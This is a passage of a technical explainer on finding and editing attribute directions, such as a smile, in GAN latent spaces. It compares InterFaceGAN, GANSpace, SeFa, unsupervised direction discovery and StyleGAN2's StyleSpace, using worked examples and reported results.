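Moving a code along either vector raises n·z. For a given increase, the shortest step is along the normal, while the step with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in standard deviations of the codes, is along the mean difference. In the example, raising n·z by 1 takes a step of length 1 along the normal, or 0.82 standard deviations. Along the mean difference, it takes a step of length 1.41, but only 0.51 standard deviations. The smaller Mahalanobis distance may matter for picture quality. Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020) found in *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* that StyleGAN2 codes edit better the closer they are to the centre of the cloud of codes, by a measure close to the Mahalanobis distance. However, moving along the mean difference also changes whatever else usually varies with smiling.

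The derivation assumes that the generator computes the smile from the code. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) starts from the opposite assumption, that a concept adds a fixed vector p to the code while everything unrelated adds random variation. The simple model behind White's balanced averages made the same kind of assumption. The mean difference is then p itself, while the normal points along Σ⁻¹p, where Σ is now the covariance of the unrelated variation. The normal tilts away from p where this reduces the effect of noisy directions, so it is better than p at detecting the concept but worse at describing what the concept adds.

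Pahde and colleagues compared the mean difference with the normal of a support vector machine's separating plane in image classifiers. They stamped text onto photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped the body parts of computer-drawn birds. Because they made these changes themselves, they could measure the true shift in the network's activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three sets of pictures, the mean difference was closer to the true shift than the normal was. The normal was better at separating pictures with the change from those without it, and Pahde and colleagues recommend it for detecting a concept.

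The choice of smile vector therefore depends on the direction of causation between the code and the smile. In a GAN, the generator makes the smile from the code, which favours the normal n. When an encoder computes the code from a photograph, the smile in the photograph affects the code, which favours the mean difference.

In practice the normal and the mean difference often point in fairly similar directions. *FastCAV* compared them in seven image classifiers and found average cosines between 0.81 and 0.90, or angles of 26 to 36 degrees. Those experiments used 60 pictures of each concept and 60 random ones in spaces of more than 140,000 dimensions, so they are a weak guide to 14,000 codes of 512 numbers. They do show that a normal can be very unstable when examples are few. Two normals for the same concept, computed with different random pictures, had an average cosine of only 0.22 to 0.45,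 depending on the classifier, compared with 0.60 to 0.83 for two mean differences.

Using a normal can reduce the correlations that troubled White, because a classifier gives less weight to a property that varies a lot among the smiling faces themselves, but it does not remove them. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) fitted linear classifiers to the codes of a CelebA sample in which smiling was correlated with being female and young, and found that the smile normals also changed apparent sex and age. These side effects grew with the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the classifier's weights small. In one set of artificial data, the measured bias rose from 0.027 to 0.072 as the penalty rose from 1 to 10,000. The classifier's formula suggests that this happens because a very strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero,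 where they point approximately along the mean difference, which includes all the correlations.

### Entanglement as an angle

Unit normals for several properties let us predict the side effects of an edit. Moving a code by αn₁ changes its signed distance from the second property's plane by α(n₁·n₂), so the dot product n₁·n₂, the cosine of the angle between the normals, measures how entangled the two properties are.

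In PGGAN, Shen and colleagues found a cosine of 0.49 between the normals for age and gender, 0.38 between age and glasses, and 0.52 between gender and glasses. The classifier's scores for the 500,000 faces had similar correlations (0.42, 0.35 and 0.47). Shen and colleagues attribute these to the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often. The smile normal was almost perpendicular to the others. Its cosine was −0.04 with pose, 0.04 with age and −0.05 with glasses, about the size expected for two random directions in 512 dimensions. Its cosine with gender was −0.10, which is negative, as White's observation would suggest. His table for CelebA implies a correlation of −0.13 between smiling and being male.

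To remove entanglement, Shen and colleagues subtract from n₁ the part that lies along n₂:

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

Subtracting from n₁ its component along n₂ gives a direction perpendicular to n₂, so moving along it leaves n₂·z unchanged. This is called conditional manipulation. For age and glasses, one can choose axes so that the glasses normal is n₂ = (1, 0) and the age normal is n₁ = (0.38, 0.925). Adding 2n₁ moves a face 0.76 towards glasses. The corrected direction is (0.38, 0.925) − 0.38 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.925), which doesn't move it towards glasses. After the corrected direction is rescaled to unit length, a step along it has to be only 8% longer than a step along n₁ to change n₁·z by the same amount.

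Holding two properties fixed takes more care when their normals are not perpendicular to each other. Subtracting 0.38 times the age normal and 0.52 times the gender normal from the glasses normal would overcorrect, so adding glasses would make faces younger and more feminine. Solving for both amounts together, with these cosines, gives 0.16 and 0.44. Shen and colleagues do this by subtracting the projection onto the plane that the two normals span. In their example pictures, the correction kept a woman from turning into a man as she aged, which had happened along the original normal.

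Like White's balancing, projection protects only properties that have a label or a classifier. In one example that held several properties fixed, the hair blended into the background. Shen and colleagues suggest that a classifier for backgrounds might have supplied the missing direction.

### Perpendicular directions that still change together

The angle between two normals is the same from either side, so if it told the whole story, ageing would add glasses as readily as glasses add age. Shen and colleagues checked by editing 2,000 generated faces, scoring them again with the classifier and averaging the changes. The scores run from 0 to 1:

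| Generator and edit | Change in age score | Change in gender score (towards male) | Change in glasses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN, moving towards older | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| PGGAN, moving towards glasses | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| StyleGAN (W), moving towards older | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| StyleGAN (W), moving towards glasses | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

In PGGAN, moving a face along the glasses direction made it look noticeably older and raised its "male" score more than its glasses score. Making a face older barely added glasses.

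The rarity of glasses may be enough to explain this. Suppose a face has glasses when its position along the glasses normal exceeds 1.6, which is true of about 5% of random faces, and counts as old when its position along the age normal exceeds 0, which is true of half. The cosine between the two normals is 0.38, so a step of 2 along either one moves the position along the other by 0.76. Ageing the faces then raises the share with glasses from 5% to 20%, while adding glasses raises the share that count as old from 50% to 78%. The second increase is almost twice the first, although both steps move the other position by the same amount. Changes in a classifier's score thus depend on how close faces already were to the threshold as well as on the angle between the directions.

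StyleGAN first converts the random input z into another vector w of the same length, and only w reaches the layers that draw the face. The spaces of these vectors are called Z and W. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, explains why W should be less entangled than Z. If the training photographs include no long-haired men, no region of Z should produce them. But Z has a fixed Gaussian shape with no gaps, so the paths through Z that change a single property have to bend around the missing combination. W can take any shape, so training can straighten these paths.

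The same paper tested this with an early version of the separating-plane method. It generated 200,000 faces and labelled them with classifiers for the 40 CelebA properties. For each property, it discarded the half of the faces whose labels were least confident and fitted a support vector machine to the rest. The score rises with the uncertainty that remains about the labels once we know which side of each plane a face falls on, and a perfect score is 1. W scored 3.79, against 10.78 for the input space of a conventional generator. Shen and colleagues also found that planes in W separated faces better than planes in Z.

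The normals in W were nearly perpendicular to one another, but moving a face along one could still change another property. Ageing a face in W raised the gender score by only 0.03, but it raised the glasses score by 0.20, more than twice as much as in PGGAN, where the normals for age and glasses have a cosine of 0.38. Projection cannot help, because the age normal in W has almost no component along the glasses normal to subtract. Shen and colleagues describe what StyleGAN learned as an "eyeglasses-included age direction" that happens to be perpendicular to the direction for glasses.

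Moving a face along the age normal doesn't change its distance from the glasses plane, but the generator draws glasses anyway. The plane therefore can't fully predict when StyleGAN draws them. Shen and colleagues suspect that the linear boundaries in W are inaccurate because the codes there are not Gaussian, and they suggest that a curved boundary might do better.

Zhu and colleagues measured how far W is from Gaussian. They computed a million codes for StyleGAN2, the next version of StyleGAN, and found that the individual numbers had heavily skewed distributions. They also fitted a Gaussian to W and generated faces from it. These faces had an FID of 76.63, compared with 2.81 for faces generated from codes computed in the usual way. FID measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones. Undoing the last step of the conversion from z to w removed most of the skew. The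 numbers then looked roughly Gaussian but still varied together. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) likewise describes the transformed codes with a full covariance matrix.

This also makes the angle between two normals an unreliable measure of how two properties correlate among random faces. The covariance of the positions along the normals is n₁ᵀΣn₂, which equals n₁·n₂ only when Σ is the identity. In the stretched cloud from the earlier example, with variances of 9 and 1, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are perpendicular, yet the positions along them have a correlation of 0.79. Perpendicular vectors therefore don't show that two properties are unrelated among the model's faces, or that editing one will leave the other unchanged.

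These problems also affected smiling. Smiling is correlated with gender in the Flickr photographs used to train StyleGAN, and moving StyleGAN's Z codes towards "male" lowered the smile score by 0.24. The same edit lowered the score by only 0.07 in both StyleGAN's W space and PGGAN.

### Which layers smile, and whose face it is afterwards

StyleGAN's generator has 18 layers, the first of which lay out the picture coarsely and the last of which add fine detail. Each layer receives its own copy of w, so a user can add the smile vector to some copies and not to others. Shen and colleagues did this for five groups of layers and measured the change in the smile score, and also the change in identity, which they took to be the cosine distance between a face-recognition network's outputs before and after the edit:

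| Layers that receive the smile vector | Change in smile score | Change in identity |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (coarsest) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2–3 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 4–5 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 6–7 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 8–17 (finest) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Almost all of the smile comes from layers 2 to 5, which is plausible because a smile moves the mouth and cheeks but leaves head position and skin texture alone. Pose depends mostly on layers 0 and 1. Editing layers 4 and 5 produces three quarters as much smile as editing layers 2 and 3, but changes the person's identity only half as much.

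When every layer received the vector, smiling changed identity less than any of the other four properties did, in both generators and both of StyleGAN's spaces:

| Edit | PGGAN | StyleGAN, Z | StyleGAN, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Glasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Even without a change of person, the score would be above zero, because the network gives slightly different outputs for two real photographs of the same person, whether or not the expression changes. Only a comparison with such pairs could show how much of the 0.21 comes from a change of person. The order of the rows is easier to interpret. Face-recognition networks learn to ignore expressions, whereas glasses and a turned head are known to make recognition harder.

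Large steps break the edit. When Shen and colleagues edited gender, faces near the boundary changed as intended, but those pushed too far no longer looked like the same person. They put the limit at about 5 units from the boundary. A PGGAN code has a length of about 22.6, so adding 5n to a code on the boundary turns it by only 12 degrees and leaves its components in every other direction unchanged. But the new code's position along n is very unusual. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far out, so the generator has had almost no training there. At still larger distances, the direction of z + αn approaches n whatever z was, so all faces drift towards the same extreme face.

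Long steps worked better in W than in Z. For example, turning a head a long way in Z also changed the skin colour, which stayed more stable in W. Shen and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to assuming a straight path and propose letting the direction depend on the starting code. A later survey, *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation* (2022), reports that other researchers had also begun to doubt that one direction suits every face.

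### One classifier to define the smile and to grade it

In InterFaceGAN, a classifier trained on CelebA selects the faces that define the smile direction. Shen and colleagues used the same classifier to score the edited faces. Moving along the smile normal raised the score by 0.5 to 0.6 in all three latent spaces, which shows that the vector reliably produces what the classifier scores as a smile. If the classifier relies partly on open mouths, the 10,000 highest-scoring faces will mostly have open mouths, so moving along the normal will open mouths and raise the score partly for that reason. Scoring the edits with the same classifier can't reveal this error. Selecting the extremes may make it worse, since the highest scores probably go to broad laughs. Shen and colleagues describe the positive end of the direction as "laughing".

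The measurements of side effects in the tables have the same limitation. A rise of 0.20 in the glasses score could in principle come from wrinkles around the eyes that the classifier mistakes for frames, although the example pictures do show glasses. Properties the classifier doesn't score, such as hair length or the background, can change without the change appearing in any table.

Smile classifiers respond to things other than smiles. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, found normals for other CelebA labels, such as youth, heavy makeup and the absence of a beard, and moved generated faces along them while a smile classifier scored the results. Before fitting each plane, they made smiling equally common on both sides of it, so that the normal would not include a smile. Several of the edits changed the smile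 score anyway. The classifier may take irrelevant features into account, or some smile may have remained in the normals despite the balancing, so that the edits really did alter the mouth. A person can often tell which explanation is right by looking at the pictures, but not from the scores alone.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, therefore used labels from human annotators instead of a classifier when they applied the separating-plane method and a form of projection to StyleGAN2 faces. They warned that any biases of a classifier "will leak into our method". Annotators also rated the edited pictures, with five levels for facial expression instead of CelebA's yes or no. Researchers can use these ratings to find unwanted changes that the directions did not prevent, and then account for them in the analysis. They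 can also check whether a smile widens steadily with α, which a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels was not trained to measure.

A second classifier trained on CelebA would inherit the same labels and their correlations, though it would be an easier check to run. Valenzuela and colleagues' program for rating the movements of facial muscles is a better example to follow, since it defines an expression by what the face does. Recent work still uses a classifier to define the smile, sometimes without a fixed direction. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains StyleGAN3 and a small smile classifier on CelebA, then changes each face's code to change the classifier's output. This definition is right for the paper's purpose, which is to explain what the classifier responds to. For adding a smile to a face, however, the method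 works only as well as the classifier can tell a smile from everything that tends to accompany one.

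## Directions found without labels

InterFaceGAN needs a classifier for each concept, so it can only find directions for concepts that somebody chose in advance. Methods without labels first compute a set of directions from the generator. A person then looks at how each one changes the pictures and may find that one adds a smile. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) computes the directions with principal component analysis (PCA).

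PCA finds the directions in which a cloud of points is most spread out. The first component is the unit vector v₁ along which the points have the largest variance. The second is the direction of largest variance perpendicular to v₁, and so on, until there are as many components as dimensions. The components are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, so each satisfies Σv = λv, where λ is the variance along v. In the stretched cloud from the previous section, with variances of 9 and 1, the first component lies along the axis with variance 9 and accounts for 90% of the total variance.

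PCA is useless on StyleGAN's Z codes, because a standard Gaussian has the same variance in every direction. Härkönen and colleagues therefore drew a million random inputs, converted each one to its W code and ran PCA on the results, which took about two minutes on a desktop computer. A user then edits a face with the formula

w′ = w + Vx

where the columns of V are the components and x is a list of slider positions that all start at zero. Setting only slider k to α gives w + αvₖ, the same kind of edit as before.

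In every generator Härkönen and colleagues tried, only the first 20 or so components changed the pose, viewpoint or overall layout. Later ones changed colours, backgrounds and details. In StyleGAN2's face generator, the first 100 of the 512 components account for 85% of the variance, and faces rebuilt from those 100 alone keep almost all their appearance.

Random directions affect the image much less than the first principal components do. With a generator of cat images, Härkönen and colleagues fixed a code's position along the first eight components and randomised the other 504. The pose stayed roughly the same while the cat and the background changed. When they randomised only the first eight, the pose changed while the cat and the background stayed roughly the same. They then repeated the test with eight random directions. Fixing those eight left almost everything free to change, and randomising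 them changed almost nothing. This is to be expected, since eight random directions out of 512 carry on average only 1.6% of the variance.

A component can still mix several concepts. The second component of the face generator turns the head but also changes apparent gender. Härkönen and colleagues reduced this mixing by adding the component only to the copies of w that enter the first three layers, so that it mostly just turned the head. Another component changes hair colour when only layers 7 and 8 receive it.

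A person has to find these edits by looking at the images. Eighteen layers allow 171 ranges, so the first 100 components alone give 17,100 candidates. Härkönen and colleagues built an interface with sliders that lets users try a component, choose the layers and name the result. They used it to find counterparts to several of InterFaceGAN's edits, usually with slightly more entanglement. They picked the examples by hand, so the pictures show that good directions exist but not how common they are.

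### Directions from the generator's weights

PCA on W codes doesn't account for what the generator does with the codes. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) introduced SeFa, which finds directions using only the generator's weights. SeFa needs no sampled pictures and takes less than a second per model.

The first step of a typical generator multiplies the code by a weight matrix A and adds a fixed vector b, so y = Az + b. If a user adds αn to the code, the result is

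A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The added term αAn doesn't contain z, so at this step the edit is identical for every face. If An were zero, the edit would have no effect. Shen and Zhou assume that the most important directions are those that change y most, so they look for the unit vector n that makes An as long as possible.

The squared length of An is nᵀAᵀAn, and n has length 1 when nᵀn = 1. To maximise the first expression under this constraint, one introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ and maximises

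nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives 2AᵀAn − 2λn = 0, or

AᵀAn = λn

So n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ shows that the squared length of An is λ, so the best n is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the next largest eigenvalues give further directions, all perpendicular to one another.

For example, if the rows of A are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the rows of AᵀA are (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 9, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. A step along the first changes y three times as much as an equal step along the second. In StyleGAN, each layer applies its own matrix to w, so SeFa stacks the matrices of the chosen layers into one tall matrix A.

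*OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace is PCA on the codes. The two methods can find the same directions in BigGAN, a generator of many kinds of objects and scenes. BigGAN has no W space, so Härkönen and colleagues ran PCA on the output of its first linear layer, whose weight matrix is A, and used regression to translate the components back into Z. If z is a standard Gaussian, that output has covariance AAᵀ, and the translated components are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which are also SeFa's directions for that layer. In StyleGAN's W space the methods can disagree, because the codes may vary widely in a direction that hardly changes the image.

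Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on PGGAN, editing 2,000 faces and scoring them with a CelebA classifier. SeFa's directions raised the pose score by 0.51 and the gender score by 0.55, almost as much as InterFaceGAN's (0.53 and 0.59). SeFa's age direction raised the age score by 0.34, compared with 0.50 for InterFaceGAN's. SeFa's smile direction also changed other attributes more than InterFaceGAN's did. It raised the age score by 0.15 and lowered the glasses score by 0.16, while InterFaceGAN's changed them by only 0.03 and −0.01.

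SeFa found no direction for glasses. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses change the picture too little to make the vector An long. They write that age and glasses share a direction, but in their table the rows for gender and glasses are identical. That direction raised the gender score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the glasses score by only 0.09, so it seems wrong to call it a glasses direction. Labels gave better results for concepts that people can already name and classify.

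SeFa did slightly better than GANSpace on StyleGAN faces. Its edits changed the intended score by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.33 for GANSpace, and people preferred them 59% of the time. But of the 50 leading directions SeFa found in the coarsest layers of an anime-face generator, annotators judged only 12 to have an obvious and meaningful effect.

### Directions that a second network can tell apart

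Neither the spread of the codes nor the size of An shows whether a direction changes one thing or several. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, trained directions to have effects that are easy to tell apart, on the theory that each such direction is more likely to change only one thing.

Each training step picks a random code z, one of K directions dₖ and an amount ε between −6 and 6. The generator, which stays fixed, produces one picture from z and another from z + εdₖ. A second network, the reconstructor, receives both pictures and estimates which direction produced the change and how far the code moved. Training adjusts the reconstructor and the directions together to reduce

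(cross-entropy for k) + 0.25 × |ε − estimated ε|

where cross-entropy is small when the reconstructor gives the right direction a high probability. If two directions both turn the head and lighten the hair, the reconstructor confuses them, so training pushes them apart.

The objective can be met with very long steps, which produce nearly identical pictures that are easy to recognise but useless for editing. Voynov and Babenko found that the vectors grew very long when their lengths were left free, so they fixed the lengths at 1. The second term also helps prevent this problem, because the reconstructor cannot estimate ε from a picture that is always the same. Without this term, the share of interpretable directions in a generator of handwritten digits fell from 47% to 27%.

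To measure that share, eleven people with experience in machine learning looked at how each direction changed ten pictures. A direction counted as interpretable if it had a consistent effect and changed a single, easily understood property. The table compares the learned directions with random ones and with the coordinate axes, each of which changes just one number in the code:

| Generator | Reconstructor's accuracy, random directions | Reconstructor's accuracy, learned directions | Interpretable, random | Interpretable, axes | Interpretable, learned |
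|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46% | 88% | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Anime faces | 85% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Celebrity faces (PGGAN) | 60% | 90% | 29% | 22% | 30% |
| Objects (BigGAN) | 76% | 85% | 19% | 66% | 69% |

For photographs of faces, training made the directions much easier for the reconstructor to distinguish but hardly more meaningful to people. Directions that each mix several attributes can still be easy to tell apart. For example, if one direction adds a smile and ten years of age, and another adds a smile and removes ten years, a network can distinguish them perfectly, although neither changes only the smile.

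The method did find directions that nobody had looked for. One direction in BigGAN's latent space turns the background white without changing the main object. Voynov and Babenko used it to label the main object in generated pictures automatically. A program they trained on these labeled pictures could pick out the main object in real photographs.

### Combinations a generator will not produce

Directions found without labels reflect the training photographs, as White's averages did. When Härkönen and colleagues made a car sportier, the background tended to become an open road, while more family-friendly cars appeared in woods or on city streets. They suggest this comes from how advertisers photograph cars. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth, and at the male extreme of a gender direction, the person seemed to be standing in front of a microphone. These edits make the intended change,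 but the claim that nothing else changes is false.

The direction that Härkönen and colleagues named "wrinkles" aged adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's. Makeup and lipstick directions worked on faces that looked female but had little or no effect on male ones. Directions for masculinity and age could otherwise be combined freely, but no combination produced a masculine little boy.

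The wrinkle vector works in only some regions of the latent space, which contradicts the claim that one vector works for every face. Adding it shifts the codes of the child and the adult equally, and by SeFa's formula, the output of the generator's first step also changes equally for both. But the later layers are not linear, so their response to that change depends on the rest of the code.

Härkönen and colleagues call these "disallowed combinations". The likely cause is that the training photographs contain almost no wrinkled children, so training did not push the generator to produce them. Their examples do not show that it cannot, since some other vector might add wrinkles to a child's face. Testing this would require searching for a code that produces such a face. The problem is less likely with smiles, because people of every age and sex smile in photographs.

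### Putting names to directions

In GANSpace, one user decides what a direction means after looking at some examples. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, asked many people to describe what directions do. They used a BigGAN trained on pictures of places, and chose directions that change the activations at one layer as little as possible, because random directions tend to change many things at once. They applied 1,280 such directions to four kinds of scene (cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets), which gave 5,120 pairs of pictures. A paid worker described the change in each pair in a sentence or two, for example that snow had appeared and it looked colder.

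Because most descriptions mention several changes, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that each direction is approximately the sum of one vector for every word in its description. They then estimated all the word vectors together by least squares, with a penalty on their length. If W is a table with a 1 wherever a description contains a word, and the rows of D are the directions, the word vectors are the rows of

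E = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹WᵀD

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Like the joint fit for CelebA labels, this can separate "snow" from "cold" as long as people sometimes use one word without the other. The labels are back, but people chose the words after seeing what the generator could do. They used 2,800 different terms, of which 1,372 appeared more than once.

To test the vectors, other workers saw a new picture and four edited versions of it, and chose the version that matched a given word. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was highest for colours, while some words failed altogether, such as "day", which scored 13% for lakes. When the researchers computed a vector from one kind of scene and applied it to another, accuracy dropped to 39%. Some of these edits were odd, such as adding kitchen appliances to a lake, but some words failed to transfer even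 when people had used them for both kinds of scene. The claim that the same vector works for every picture therefore holds much better within one kind of scene than across several.

Schwettmann and colleagues also collected descriptions of random directions and of GANSpace's. People's descriptions were most similar in meaning for the new directions (0.393), and slightly less similar for GANSpace's (0.343) than for random ones (0.375). Large variance along a direction evidently doesn't guarantee that people will see the same change.

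### Why pictures alone cannot settle the directions

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can do without labels and human judgement altogether in the general case.

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, and that in some generator G the first controls smiling and the second controls age. Rotate the code by defining

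u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both new numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so u is also a standard Gaussian. A second generator that takes u, rotates it back to z and applies G therefore produces the same pictures as G, with the same frequencies. But raising u₁ by 1 raises both z₁ and z₂ by 0.71, which adds a smile and makes the person older. No number of photographs can show which generator is the right one.

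The theorem covers any code whose numbers are independent and have a probability density. One converts each number into a standard Gaussian, rotates the result so that every new number depends on every old one, and converts back. Infinitely many rotations do this. A method therefore needs either labels or built-in assumptions about the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues add that suitable assumptions may well work in practice, since real data could have structure that a method can exploit.

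They then trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple pictures with known properties, using six methods meant to give each number in the code a separate meaning. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated those properties. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point of training. They found no reliable way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels.

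Independent component analysis (ICA) makes a stronger assumption than PCA. PCA makes the positions along different components uncorrelated, while ICA looks for components that are statistically independent. ICA works only if at most one component is Gaussian, because independent Gaussians of equal variance stay independent after any rotation. It therefore cannot find meaningful directions in Z, but it might in W, where the codes are not exactly Gaussian. Even W seems close to Gaussian, however, since Härkönen and colleagues found that positions along StyleGAN2's principal components were already nearly independent and had roughly bell-shaped distributions.

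In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) replaced PCA with ICA in GANSpace. Both methods found a smile direction in StyleGAN2 and in a much smaller GAN. With 100 components, ICA also found directions for weight, brightness and background that the researchers did not find with PCA, and its edits looked less entangled to them. The improvement was much smaller with 20 components.

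Their numerical evidence is weak. They measured the FID between 1,000 generated faces and the same faces after random edits, and obtained 25.3 with PCA and 20.1 with ICA, where lower means more similar. But an edit that did nothing would get the best possible score, so ICA's lower score may only mean that its edits were smaller. Härkönen and colleagues had also already used PCA to find a control for lightness and background, by restricting a component to one layer.

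### Why the methods still find something

The theorem applies to a method that receives only pictures, while GANSpace, SeFa, and Voynov and Babenko's method start from a particular trained generator, which gives them more information. If someone rotates the code and adjusts the first weight matrix to compensate, SeFa's eigenvectors rotate too and produce the same edits. SeFa assumes that the directions with the largest effect are the meaningful ones. When two eigenvalues are equal, every rotation of their eigenvectors is equally good, so the theorem's ambiguity returns.

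Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, computed how fast the generated picture changes as the code moves a small distance in each direction, using a measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the picture's features with respect to the code, the squared speed along a unit vector n is nᵀJᵀJn. This is SeFa's expression with the whole generator in place of its first step. In every GAN they tested, the eigenvalues of JᵀJ spanned five to ten orders of magnitude, and a few were much larger than the rest. In the face generators, moving the code along the leading eigenvectors turned the head or changed apparent sex or age.

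Much the same directions had a strong effect on the image throughout the latent space. Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors at one code, measured their effect at another, and compared it with the eigenvalues there. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation averaged 0.93 in BigGAN, 0.87 to 0.89 in the W spaces of two versions of StyleGAN, and 0.64 to 0.73 in their Z spaces. A single vector therefore has a better chance of working on many faces in W than in Z. Researchers later adapted SeFa to diffusion models, which have a separate latent space for every timestep, as *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) points out.

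The eigenvalues are unequal because of training. In BigGAN, the later layers also strongly amplify the directions that the first layers amplify most. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights, this agreement disappeared and the eigenvalues became more equal. The agreement between layers also explains why SeFa works so well using the first step alone. The generator's design can favour some directions too. Voynov and Babenko's judges found 66% of BigGAN's coordinate axes interpretable, probably because BigGAN feeds different parts of the code to different layers.

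None of this explains why a strong direction should match a single human concept. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021) found GAN directions that each correlated almost perfectly with only one known property of the pictures, and called this a surprising result that needed a theoretical explanation. When Wang and Ponce showed edits from four generators to 185 people, 93.5% saw a change along the ten strongest directions and only 48.5% along the ten weakest. But people found the strongest directions no easier to describe than random directions perpendicular to the top 15, and only slightly more consistent from picture to picture (6.7 against 6.4 on a scale of 1 to 9).

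Ranking directions by size makes a smile harder to find. A smile changes a small part of the picture, while turning the head changes nearly all of it, so the smile may appear far down the list or as part of a stronger direction. A label-free search is most useful for discovering what a generator can vary, and someone who already wants a smile will usually do better with labelled examples.

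## Single settings of StyleGAN2 that control one feature

One can search deeper inside the generator for a single number that affects only the mouth, rather than look for a direction in the whole latent code. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) found such numbers in StyleGAN2. The paper's smile vector has 9,088 entries, and only one is nonzero.

### From Z to W to S

StyleGAN2 turns the random input z into w, as the original StyleGAN does. Each layer of the generator then multiplies w by its own matrix and adds a fixed vector, which gives the settings for that layer. Wu and colleagues call the space of all these settings StyleSpace, or S, and each number in it a channel. A model that makes pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has these latent spaces:

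| Space | Numbers per face | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | The random input |
| W | 512 | The transformed input, identical for every layer |
| W+ | 9,216 | A separate w for each of the 18 layers |
| S | 9,088 | 6,048 channels for feature maps and 3,040 for colour |

A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly a pattern appears at each place in the picture. Each layer combines a stack of these maps into new ones, and a channel of S determines how much one incoming map contributes to the new ones. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) implements this by multiplying the weights applied to that map by the channel's value. The layer then divides the weights for each outgoing map by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that no map can grow without limit.

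Suppose an outgoing map combines three incoming maps with weights 1, 2 and 2, and all three channels are set to 1. Dividing the weights by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 3, gives final weights of 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67. Doubling the first channel changes the weights to 2, 2 and 2, which become 0.58 each after the division, so the first map contributes more and the other two slightly less. Doubling all three channels would leave the final weights unchanged.

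The channel scales its map equally at every point, so its effect is local only if the map is active in just one part of the face. A single number in w, by contrast, can affect every channel in every layer, which Wu and colleagues think is why changing one usually changes several attributes at once.

The axes of S are also less arbitrary than those of W. The matrices that follow w could undo any rotation of it, but a rotation in S cannot be undone this way, because each channel belongs to one feature map and the generator applies a nonlinear function to each map separately. The ambiguity in Locatello and colleagues' theorem therefore does not directly apply to S.

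### Counting attributes per number

Wu and colleagues compared the spaces using scores from *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018). For each attribute, one trains a program to predict it from the latent code and records how much the program relies on each number in the code.

Disentanglement measures whether each number is useful for predicting only one attribute. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of number i's importance that goes to attribute j, and there are K attributes, the score of number i is

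Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

A number's disentanglement score is 1 if the number matters for only one attribute and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the more important numbers. Completeness applies the same formula to each attribute instead of each number. It is 1 if a single number carries all the information about an attribute and 0 if every number in the code contributes equally.

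Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and labelled them with classifiers for the 40 CelebA attributes. For each of the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common, they kept the 2% of faces that the classifier scored highest and the 2% it scored lowest. Informativeness, the third score, measures how accurately the programs predicted the attributes.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
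|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

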